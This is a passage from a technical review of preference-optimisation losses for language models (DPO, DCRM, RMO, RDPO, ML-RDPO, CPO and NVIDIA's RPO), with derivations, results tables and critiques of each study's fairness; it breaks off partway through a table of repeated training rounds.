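Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found that an iterative form of DPO was less sensitive to the minimum rating difference. Raising it from 1 to 5 changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points. There was no unfiltered run to compare against, so the result doesn't show whether filtering helped.

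A pair can also be a poor choice if its responses differ in irrelevant ways. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on pairs whose preferred response always came from a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B, and whose rejected response came from Mistral-7B. The raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in the model's answers were emoji tokens.

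Their remedy is Distance Calibrated Reward Margin, or DCRM, where "margin" means the score difference:

DCRM = (σ(score difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1).

The edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference compares how likely the reference model is to produce each response. Score differences in these datasets averaged only a few hundredths of a point, and for such small values the numerator is about a quarter of the score difference, so DCRM roughly measures the improvement in score per unit of change.

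Across their training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the score difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances, so either distance alone predicted the gain almost as well as the full formula. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench.

Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select pairs from existing pools of responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for this method and for selecting the pairs with the largest score difference from the same pools.

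| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest score difference | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | itself | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | itself | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B | itself | 27.0 | 28.1 |
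| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 26.1 |

The average gain is 1.8 points. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance could explain a gain of this size in one row, but it is less likely to explain why no row shows a loss. The score still matters, since choosing the closest pairs regardless of score lowered Llama-2's win rate on its own responses to 14.8%.

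These results seem to conflict with the work on falling probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* traced the problem to pairs whose responses have similar representations inside the model, and the pairs that DCRM favours may well be similar in this way too, since they are close in wording. Most of the pairs DCRM selected were still hundreds of edits apart, which may be far enough to avoid the problem. Huang and Goyal judged the models by their answers and didn't track the probabilities of the chosen responses.

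### Selecting pairs by the implicit gap

A large score difference is also less useful if the policy has already learnt it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the Huang who wrote R2M), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, rank pairs by the absolute score difference minus the absolute value of the policy's current implicit gap. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy's implicit gap favoured the right one by 5.5. This pair therefore gets a low priority of 0.7. With signed gaps, its priority would have been 11.7, and training would have concentrated on the reward model's mistake.

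The ranking resembles RPO's comparison between implicit and target gaps, but it affects only which pairs are selected for training. DPO can still push a selected pair's implicit gap past the target.

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, AAAI 2026) uses no reward model. It defines the margin as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy. It filters out pairs that look mislabelled or ambiguous, mixes large and small margins within each batch, and adds a loss that pushes up margins below the median.

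They tested it on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using about 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting point.

| Model | DPO, random batches | DPO, mixed batches | Full RMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8 | 59.7 | 61.3 |

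The gains are consistent, but the explanation for the batch effect is doubtful. Mixing raised the variance of margins within batches by only 7% to 8%. When Ru and colleagues grouped similar margins together, the variance fell by about 97%, yet three of the four models lost no more than about one point. If variance explained the gains, grouping should have had a much larger effect than mixing. The balance between batches may matter more, or some of the differences may be noise.

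### No ceiling on the gap

None of these methods adds a term that shrinks an implicit gap once it is too large. In the example with scores of 9 and 8, Zhang and colleagues say the ideal policy writes A with probability 1 when asked for a 9 and B with probability 1 when asked for an 8. Both implicit gaps are then infinite, so augmentation gives each pair two unlimited gaps instead of one.

Their Qwen2 and Gemma-2 runs did have a finite target, but not because of augmentation. They used soft labels with 70% confidence in both ordinary and augmented DPO, which sets a target gap of 0.85. With their β of 0.01, the odds would have to rise by a factor of nearly 10³⁷ to reach that gap, so the target hardly restrained training.

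Any protection against over-optimisation therefore has to come from the data. The best evidence for it comes from the SPPO model, which had already trained on UltraFeedback. More DPO on the same dataset lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by 2.9 points, while DPO on the augmented data raised it by 5.4. The augmented examples were still useful when the ordinary ones had become harmful, but we can't tell from a single result after training whether quality would later have peaked and fallen.

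RMO adds an extra loss to widen the gap. When Ru and colleagues increased the weight of this loss from 0 to 3 on Llama-3.2-1B, the margins grew and the model ranked the pairs more accurately. Its win rate peaked at a weight of 2 and then fell.

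## Rating gaps as margins: a 2026 comparison

The DPO loss can also use ratings directly, alongside the label that records which response won. In February 2026 Viano and colleagues derived two ways of doing this and compared them with DPO, IPO, distillation and NVIDIA's RPO, among others. Both use the rating gap, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. RDPO (Ratings DPO) treats the rating gap as a margin that the implicit gap should exceed. ML-RDPO, where ML stands for maximum likelihood, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the implicit gap and the rating gap, so unlike RDPO it can narrow an implicit gap that has grown too wide.

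### Deriving the two losses

RDPO starts from the RLHF objective and adds the rating to the reward:

average of [r + (β/β₁) × rating] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r is the hidden reward behind the labels, and β₁ sets how much training trusts the ratings. A smaller β₁ means more trust. By the same algebra as in DPO, the best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β + rating/β₁). Solving for r gives

r = β log(π/π₀) − (β/β₁) × rating + a term that depends only on the prompt.

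The last term cancels, as in DPO. With a for the implicit gap and g for the rating gap, the loss is

−log σ(a − (β/β₁) × g).

When β₁ is very large, the ratings have almost no effect and the loss is close to DPO's. The loss has the same form as the one Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, so the new parts are mainly the derivation and the guarantees that come with it.

ML-RDPO treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with variance V and that, for a given pair, they are independent of the label. The probability of seeing both the label and the rating is then a product of two probabilities, and minus its logarithm is, up to a constant,

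−log σ(a) + (g − a)² / (2V).

The left-hand term is the DPO loss and the right-hand term is the distillation loss, with a weight that grows as V shrinks.

Viano and colleagues also derive RIPO, which replaces RDPO's log-sigmoid with IPO's squared loss and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. Its target for the implicit gap is (β/β₁) × g + ½. The added ½ creates a small version of IPO's conflict between targets. If three responses have ratings of 9, 7 and 5 and β equals β₁, the targets for the two neighbouring pairs are 2.5 each and add up to 5, but the target for the best against the worst is 4.5.

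### A margin and a distance on the same pair

Viano and colleagues note that a log-sigmoid loss doesn't penalise an implicit gap for overshooting its margin. They give no worked example, so the numbers below are calculated from their formulas. The rating gap is 2, β and β₁ are both 0.1, and V is 1/100, which are the values they used in their main runs. Positive numbers widen the implicit gap and negative numbers narrow it.

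| Implicit gap | DPO | RDPO | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.88 | +200.5 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −200 |
| 6 | +0.002 | +0.02 | −400 |

When the implicit gap reaches the rating gap of 2, RDPO still pushes it wider as strongly as DPO does at the start of training. This push weakens as the gap grows but never changes sign. ML-RDPO's two terms balance where a = 2 + V × (1 − σ(a)), which is about 2.001, so with this V its target is almost exactly that of distillation.

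RDPO also does no more than DPO to protect a good answer that narrowly lost, the problem that motivated RPO. For a rating gap of 0.2 and an implicit gap of 2, RDPO widens the implicit gap with a force of 0.14, slightly more than DPO's 0.12, whereas RPO narrows it with a force of 0.33.

RDPO would have a finite optimum if many people labelled each pair and sometimes disagreed. If the true reward gap were also 2, the labels would bring a − g to 2, so the implicit gap would settle at 4. RDPO counts the same difference in quality twice, once through the rating and once through the labels. This is the same as halving the KL coefficient when the ratings are accurate and β₁ equals β.

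### The guarantees

The theory compares two sources of error. Let R be the largest possible reward, N the number of pairs, |Π| the number of policies the model can represent, δ the accepted chance of failure and c a constant. The error from learning through comparisons alone is

E(comparisons) = c × R² × e^(4R) × log(|Π|/δ) / N.

E(ratings) is the average squared difference between the rating gap and the gap in the annotator's hidden reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, RDPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

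√(C × min[E(comparisons), E(ratings)]),

where C measures coverage. The known bound for DPO has the same form but contains only E(comparisons). RDPO thus has a better guarantee when the ratings are accurate and keeps DPO's guarantee when they are not. The difference can be enormous, because e^(4R) is already 485 million when R is 5. But the rating error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so with enough comparisons the ratings stop mattering.

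ML-RDPO's bound is a constant times

√(C × min[R² × e^(4R), R² + V] × log(|Π|/δ) / N).

With low-noise ratings, the exponential gives way to R² + V, and the bound keeps shrinking as N grows.

Both results assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that rewards are bounded, that all pairs come independently from one source of responses, and that the model can represent the best policy for any bounded reward. C must cover every policy the model might become, including those that favour responses rare in the data. RDPO's guarantee also requires β₁ = β × E(ratings) / E(comparisons), but developers know neither error in practice. The guarantee measures the shortfall with a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is 0.05 in the main runs, not 0.1.

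ML-RDPO's independence assumption is doubtful in the main experiment. The ratings and preferences in UltraFeedback come from the same source, so the preference label adds little beyond the sign of the rating gap. Preference labels from humans and ratings from a model would fit the theory better.

### The trial

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, each after supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Using a judge from a different company than the rater makes it less likely that a method wins just by learning the judge's own tastes. These were the best methods:

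| Starting model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RPO | RDPO |
| Mistral-7B | ML-RDPO | RDPO |
| Zephyr-7B | ML-RDPO | RDPO |

RDPO was best in three of the six settings and second or third in the others. Averaged over the three starting models, RDPO came first and ML-RDPO second. In direct comparisons between the trained models, ML-RDPO generally beat RDPO on Mistral and Zephyr but did slightly worse on Llama. Methods that used only labels or only ratings did worse in all six settings.

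The ranking of the methods was less clear in much smaller models. Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for three SmolLM2 models, because the best settings at 7 or 8 billion parameters didn't carry over. RPO and RIPO were best at 135 million parameters, with RDPO third. The three were comparable at 360 million, and RDPO clearly led at 1.7 billion. RDPO's win rate against the starting model was above 90% at every size. ML-RDPO did less well in this family, though it still beat DPO and distillation.

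### How fair was the comparison?

RDPO and ML-RDPO received more tuning than some of the competing methods. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ and five of V on Zephyr, chose the best by AlpacaEval win rate, and reused them for Llama and Mistral. Zephyr on AlpacaEval is also one of the six settings in the trial, so ML-RDPO's win there partly reflects this choice. RDPO's three wins on ArenaHard are less affected.

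The settling points in the table are calculated from the ML-RDPO formula for a rating gap of 2, and the win rates come from the paper. The untrained Zephyr model scored 15.1%, and most of the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.5 points.

| ML-RDPO: V | Implicit gap settles at | Win rate (%) | RDPO: β₁ | Margin per rating point | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.108 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
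| 1/10 | 2.012 | 17.7 | 1/10 | 1 | 23.4 |
| 1/50 | 2.002 | 19.1 | 1/40 | 4 | 17.8 |
| 1/100 | 2.001 | 23.5 | 1/100 | 10 | 16.0 |
| 1/200 | 2.001 | 19.6 | 1/125 | 12.5 | 15.2 |

ML-RDPO's targets are almost the same in every row, but its win rates range from 2.4% to 23.5%. Even for a tied pair, changing V from 1/100 to 1 moves the settling point by only 0.4. So the target can't explain most of the variation, and how training approaches it must matter a great deal.

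ML-RDPO with V = 1/100 is practically distillation with a larger weight on the loss, but Viano and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and distillation with 10⁻⁷. They also used the lower rate for IPO, along with a β of 0.8 instead of 0.1 and an adjustment for response length. ML-RDPO's lead over distillation may therefore come more from the optimiser settings than from the added labels.

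The learning rate may have hurt the DPO baseline too. RDPO with β₁ = 1 is nearly DPO, since its margin is only a tenth of the rating gap, and it left Zephyr worse than before training. DPO doesn't usually make this model worse. *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from the same Zephyr checkpoint and also used UltraFeedback, but with half the learning rate. There, DPO raised the average score on six academic tests from 58.1 to 63.0. The two trials used different tests, so this is only a hint that a lower rate would have helped DPO in the 2026 trial.

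There is a separate problem with RPO. NVIDIA's divergence weights the logarithms by the reward model's win probabilities, but Viano and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order, which weights them by the policy's. With b for the target gap, the push on the implicit gap changes from σ(b) − σ(a) to

σ(a) × (1 − σ(a)) × (b − a).

Both versions of the loss have their minimum at the target, but the reversed one is nearly flat far from it. With a target of 4 and an implicit gap of 10, the gradient pulling the gap back down has size 0.018 in NVIDIA's version and 0.0003 in the reversed one. With an implicit gap of −6, where the policy has the pair badly wrong, the gradients pushing the gap up have sizes 0.98 and 0.02. Viano and colleagues call RPO difficult to tune and blame the "non-smoothness" of its loss. Both versions are smooth, but flat regions could also make tuning difficult.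 If their code follows their formula, the trial tested a weaker variant of NVIDIA's method.

The error bars cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs. The win rates in the main trial come from one checkpoint per method, so they can't show whether RDPO's unlimited gaps would have caused problems later.

### When the ratings are wrong

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs, left the labels unchanged, and trained Llama on the data with RDPO. With β₁ = 1/10, performance hardly changed. With β₁ = 1/40, which gives the ratings four times as much weight, performance dropped quickly as the share of swapped pairs rose.

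The formula explains part of this. A swapped pair with a true rating gap of 2 enters the loss with a gap of −2. At β₁ = 1/10 the starting push falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and at β₁ = 1/40 it falls from nearly 1 to 0.0003. The push still goes in the direction of the label, so a bad rating can make RDPO ignore a pair but not learn it backwards. But ignoring up to 30% of the pairs doesn't obviously explain a quick drop, and the swapped ratings may also change how the remaining pairs interact.

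A distance does not give this protection. For the same swapped pair, ML-RDPO with V = 1/100 settles at an implicit gap of −1.99, so the policy learns to favour the rejected response. Distillation has the same weakness. In both methods, the ratings set the ceiling that restrains the policy, so wrong ratings misdirect it. Viano and colleagues ran the swap test only on RDPO, so nobody knows how much this weakness would have harmed ML-RDPO's results.

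They also added zero-mean random noise to the ratings. On all three models, RDPO did about equally well with either value of β₁ when the noise was small, and better with β₁ = 1/10 when it was large. Random noise is a mild test because it favours no particular kind of response. A rater that consistently overrates long answers would be a harder test, and the trial didn't include one.

Missing ratings are another practical problem, since ratings cost more to collect than preferences. For an unrated pair, ML-RDPO can drop the squared term and keep the DPO term, while RDPO first has to estimate the missing ratings with a separate model fitted to the rated pairs. When Viano and colleagues removed half the ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral. But at the start of training, the tuned V gives a rated pair with a gap of 2 a push of about 200, compared with 0.5 for an unrated pair,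 so the result may mostly show that half the ratings are enough for something close to distillation.

### Adding and removing a ceiling

RDPO's proof allows only policies that keep a − (β/β₁) × g within a fixed range. This restriction puts a ceiling on the implicit gap, which the loss does not, but Viano and colleagues left it out of their main runs. In a further test, they added a penalty that grows linearly once a pair leaves the range. It improved the results for Llama and Mistral and worsened them for Zephyr. They describe the differences as "not remarkable" and consider the penalty optional. A loose ceiling therefore made little difference at the length of training they used.

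*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared loss with a fixed target, but nearly switches the loss off for pairs that have passed the target. The method has no reference model. It takes the average log-probability per token of each response and divides the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum. For example, averages of −0.5 and −1.0 give a relative gap of 0.33. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct run below, the target ξ was 0.35, which was higher than 95% of the relative gaps before training.

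| Treatment of pairs past the target | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost no pull back | 57.5 |
| No pull back | 57.2 |
| Full squared penalty | 21.7 |

The model scored 24.0% before training, so the two-sided penalty eliminated the gain from training. Fan and colleagues found that the penalty made chosen responses less likely and rejected ones more likely.

This is the most direct comparison of a margin with a distance, because nothing else in the loss changed. But every pair had the same target, so the two-sided version pushed the gap for a clear win back to the same size as the gap for a near-tie. A target that grows with the rating gap avoids this, and ML-RDPO's results show that a two-sided penalty can train a good model. The result is stronger evidence against using the same ceiling for every pair than against ceilings in general.

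### Margins without ratings

Two other methods set a different margin for each pair without ratings. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the reference model may favour the rejected response. Suppose it makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one. With a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best RLHF policy improves the odds by a factor of only 7.4, so it still makes the rejected response 20 times as likely. DPO's loss can also fall while the policy still favours the rejected response, because the loss rewards improvement over the reference model.

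Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), published in May 2026, subtracts a margin inside DPO's sigmoid:

γ × [1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x)].

The margin is large when the reference model assigns both responses a low probability. Unlike RDPO's margin, it doesn't depend on how much better the chosen response is. As printed, the formula also makes the margin extremely large, since a 100-token response with a probability of one half per token has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so a working version needs some rescaling, such as averaging per token, which the printed algorithm doesn't show.

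On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. CPO's lead was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. In that test, which used a newer judge, DPO scored 15.5% to 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and CPO scored 24.3% to 27.6%.

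They estimate that 45.5% of the training pairs have the problem even with the undamaged model, but this is probably an overestimate. The difference in log-probability between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47, and longer responses are less likely simply because they contain more tokens. With a spread that wide and an average reward correction of only 0.2, nearly half the pairs would count as problems even if the reference model had no overall preference for rejected responses. CPO corrects for a poor starting point, but its margin strengthens the outward push and sets no upper limit, so it offers no obvious protection against over-optimisation.

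Yu and colleagues instead get the margin from the policy itself. They put an instruction in front of the prompt that asks for a response with a usefulness of 100 out of 100, and compute the implicit gap again with this longer prompt. Their loss is

−log σ(a − λ × prompted gap),

where λ sets the size of the margin and each update treats the prompted gap as a constant. Without the added instruction, the margin would just be a fraction of the ordinary implicit gap and would carry no new information. The method rests on the assumption that the model can already tell better responses from worse ones.

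With GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its DPO counterpart on 64% of Vicuna-Bench questions and lost on 23%. The Zephyr model averaged 64.5 on the six academic tests with the new method and 63.0 with DPO. With more training pairs, DPO's scores fell on four of the six tests, while the new method's scores improved on three of those four. This suggests that the new method resists overfitting somewhat, although academic tests don't measure the quality of open-ended answers.

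Yu and colleagues also found smaller implicit gaps than with DPO during training, which they take to mean that the method doesn't always push responses apart. The formula suggests the opposite, because subtracting a positive margin strengthens that push. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between the implicit gap and the difference in GPT-4's ratings rose only from 0.21 with DPO to 0.26. With so few pairs, the rise could be chance, and both correlations seem too low for a model's own gap to be a good substitute for a rating.

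## NVIDIA's comparison with a known judge

When a method that uses scores fails to beat DPO, the cause may be the loss or the scores. Sun and colleagues separated these explanations in January 2025 by treating one reward model as the ground truth. They used it to label the training data, supply the scores for RPO and grade the finished policies. RPO therefore had perfect information about how much better each chosen response was, so any advantage of score differences over plain labels had a good chance of appearing in the results.

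### A reward model as the truth

The judge was NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B reward model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from the Nemotron chat model, then used the fine-tuned models as starting points and reference models for preference training. For that training they took another 120,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the judge scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random response as the rejected one.

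NVIDIA used 1,024 further prompts to tune settings and pick checkpoints, and another 1,024 to test the final policies. It also tested them on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which are less like the training prompts. The win rate is how often the judge scores the policy's response above the fine-tuned model's, so a policy unchanged from the fine-tuned model scores 50%.

### From two responses to a group

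NVIDIA's original loss compares two responses. Sun and colleagues extended it to any number K. Let a₁ to a_K be the implicit rewards of the responses and b₁ to b_K their scores multiplied by η. The softmax function turns each list into probabilities that add up to one:

q_k(a) = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)).

The new loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is the sum over responses of q_k(b) × log[q_k(b) / q_k(a)]. Adding a constant to every implicit reward doesn't change the softmax, so the partition function cancels, as it does for a pair of responses.

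Only two parts of the loss depend on the policy: log(exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)), and minus the sum of q_k(b) × a_k. The derivative with respect to a_k is q_k(a) for the first part and −q_k(b) for the second. Training moves against the gradient, so the push on response k is

q_k(b) − q_k(a).

A response gains probability if its share is larger under the judge than under the policy. With two responses, the difference between these shares is the σ(b) − σ(a) of the original RPO.

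Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, had published the same loss a year earlier. They derived it from the task of identifying which of K responses comes from the ideal policy when the others come from the reference model. The softmax of the scores gives each response's probability of being the one from the ideal policy. They also found that the chosen responses still became less likely during training, because the loss compares responses only with each other.

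The squared distance needs an extra step because the partition function doesn't cancel when a single implicit reward is compared with a single score. Sun and colleagues first subtract from each implicit reward the average of the other responses' implicit rewards, and do the same with the scores. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the adjusted rewards and the adjusted scores.

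### When a squared distance is reinforcement learning

Both losses also work online. At each step the policy generates K responses, the judge scores them, and the loss updates the policy. In this setting the squared loss is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an existing reinforcement-learning method.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. In RLHF the reward includes the KL penalty, which for a single response is β log(π/π₀), its implicit reward. With η = 1, the penalised reward is therefore u_k = b_k − a_k, and RLOO gives response k the weight

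w_k = u_k − average of the other u's.

The squared loss is ½(w₁² + … + w_K²). If a_k rises by a small amount, w_k falls by that amount and every other w rises by 1/(K − 1) of it. The push on response k is therefore w_k minus the sum of the other weights divided by K − 1. Since all the weights add up to zero, the others sum to −w_k, and the push simplifies to

K/(K − 1) × w_k.

With four responses, this is four-thirds of the RLOO weight, and changing the learning rate can compensate for the difference. *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average of the whole group instead and derives the same loss up to a constant.

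The equivalence requires the policy to write its own training responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) considers the case where another policy writes them and also serves as the reference model. The gradient of the RLHF objective then equals that of the squared loss, except that each response's contribution is multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that wrote it. The two gradients are equal when the policies are identical and diverge as training proceeds. The same squared loss can therefore train a policy quite differently on stored responses than on new ones.

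The table compares the two online methods on four responses at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. The second row changes only the top score.

| Scores × η | KL-type RPO: push on each response | RLOO: weight on each response |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | +0.28, −0.05, −0.05, −0.18 | +1.33, 0, 0, −1.33 |
| 10, 1, 1, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +9.33, −2.67, −2.67, −4.00 |

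The KL-type push never exceeds 1 in size, so one extreme score can't dominate a batch, whereas RLOO's weights grow in proportion to the scores.

The softmax makes the choice of η important, though. Kaddour (2026) points out in *Target Policy Optimization* that scores of 1, 0 and −1 give a gentle preference, while 100, 0 and −100 give near-certainty, although the ranking is the same. His method avoids this by rescaling the scores within each group. Sun and colleagues tuned η instead. If four responses score 5.5, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.1, the best one's target share is 30% with η = 1 and 96% with η = 20. At η = 20, the target contains little information beyond which response won.

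### Stored pairs: no gain over DPO

For the offline comparison, Sun and colleagues included two other methods that use no scores. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. KTO learns from unpaired responses marked good or bad. The table shows win rates in percent. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals, and the 70B figures come from single runs.

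| Method | 8B, test prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| KL-type RPO, 2 responses | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| KL-type RPO, 4 responses | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared RPO, 2 responses | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
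| Squared RPO, 4 responses | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 76.1 | 73.4 |

Even with the true judge's scores, RPO did not beat DPO. The 8B results are a tie, since the intervals overlap and the order reverses on AlpacaEval. At 70B, DPO led by 3.0 points on the test prompts and 1.3 on AlpacaEval, but differences of this size may mean little. When Sun and colleagues trained the 70B model offline with KL-type RPO again for another experiment, it scored 75.9% on the test prompts, 2.8 points below the table's figure for two responses. A separate DPO run at 8B scored 68.0%, compared with the 70.5% average. The settings may have differed, but a single run can't establish a three-point lead.

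A tie with DPO is also weaker evidence about the value of score differences than it seems. Sun and colleagues tuned η up to 100, where RPO practically becomes DPO, so a well-tuned RPO should at worst perform about as well as DPO.

The way the training pairs were built may also have limited how much score differences could help. The chosen response was always the best of its group, so DPO never reinforced a poor answer just because it beat a worse one. Pairing the best response with a random one also makes near-ties slightly rarer. If each prompt had four responses and their scores followed a bell curve, the two scores would be within a fifth of a standard deviation of each other in about 7% of these pairs, compared with 11% of randomly drawn pairs.

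The perfect labels probably mattered more. RPO pushes close pairs apart less strongly than DPO does, which helps when those pairs are often mislabelled. In this experiment the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred, even when the scores were close, so DPO's stronger push was always in the right direction. Real preference data would contain more wrong labels, so RPO could help more, but the scores it relies on would also contain errors.

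Training was also short, with each run making one pass over the data, or about 470 updates. Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each run that the true judge scored highest on the validation prompts. NVIDIA had introduced RPO because long DPO runs overfitted, but comparing the methods at their best checkpoints would hide the difference if DPO's quality peaked earlier or fell faster than RPO's. Sun and colleagues recommend offline RPO to developers who have plenty of human labels, but their results don't support choosing it over DPO.

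The evidence against the squared distance is stronger. At 8B it was about 6 points behind KL-type RPO on the test prompts and 10 on AlpacaEval, both well outside the intervals, and it was also behind in both comparisons at 70B. If the ratio of η to β is the same, both losses are smallest at the same policy, so the target can't explain the gap. One possible cause is the learning rate, which Sun and colleagues kept the same for all the offline RPO runs. Viano and colleagues had to lower it for distillation, the two-response version.

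Using four responses instead of two brought no consistent improvement either, although Chen and colleagues had found one. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the same KL-type loss, going from two responses to four raised its MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 90.7% to 92.4%. They criticise the best-against-random recipe for discarding the scores and the remaining responses. Their responses came from several models, so a third or fourth could give the policy new information, whereas Sun and colleagues' responses all came from one model and probably resembled each other more. Benchmark noise could also account for part of Chen and colleagues' small gains.

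### New responses and repeated rounds

Online training with the true judge improved on offline training for both losses and both model sizes. The online runs used four responses per prompt.

| Online method | 8B, test prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-type RPO | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| RLOO (squared RPO) | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 78.5 | 76.1 |

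The 70B runs lasted at most 250 updates of 64 prompts, so they used only 13% of the prompts available to the offline runs. Generating new responses evidently made up for having fewer prompts, but not for the choice of loss, since RLOO at 70B still scored about 3 points lower than DPO trained on stored pairs.

At 70B, KL-type RPO beat RLOO by 7.2 points on the test prompts. KL-type RPO's reward rose faster, while its KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly. Several 70B RLOO runs crashed partway through, but none of the KL-type runs did. At 8B, with three runs of each method, the difference on the test prompts was under one point. Much of the 70B gap may therefore be due to RLOO's instability at that size.

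KL grew more slowly under KL-type RPO even though its target policy was at least as far from the reference model as RLOO's, and probably much further. The policy with the lowest loss is proportional to π₀ × exp(ηr/β), so the ratio η/β determines its distance from the reference model. For the 70B runs, Sun and colleagues searched ratios from 1,000 to 10,000 for KL-type RPO and from about 33 to 1,000 for RLOO. At a ratio of 1,000, the target policy raises the odds of one response over another by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ if its reward is 0.1 points higher. A run of 250 updates is unlikely to get that far on most groups, so the target probably set the direction of the updates without limiting how far the policy moved.

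A better explanation is how the softmax turns scores into training updates. Sun and colleagues liken its effect to the normalisation in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. They did not test GRPO or a version of RLOO with normalised rewards, so their comparison can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of matching two distributions.

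Kaddour's experiments suggest that the matching helps too. His method also makes each update proportional to a difference between two softmax probabilities. He trained small transformers to transform sequences of ten symbols, with a reward only if the whole output was correct. Matching the target left 7.4% of sequences wrong, compared with 50.4% for GRPO with the same number of prompts. A version that kept the normalised scores but used them as ordinary reinforcement-learning weights got over 99% wrong. This task is very different from open-ended conversation, and its reward can't be exploited. The result is evidence of better optimisation, which is useful only if the scores are right.

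Sun and colleagues also repeated training for three rounds, resetting the reference model each time as NVIDIA had done for Nemotron. The table gives win rates on the test prompts against the original fine-tuned model.

| Round | 70B, online KL-type RPO | 70B, offline KL-type RPO | 8B, offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 75.9 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 76.1 |
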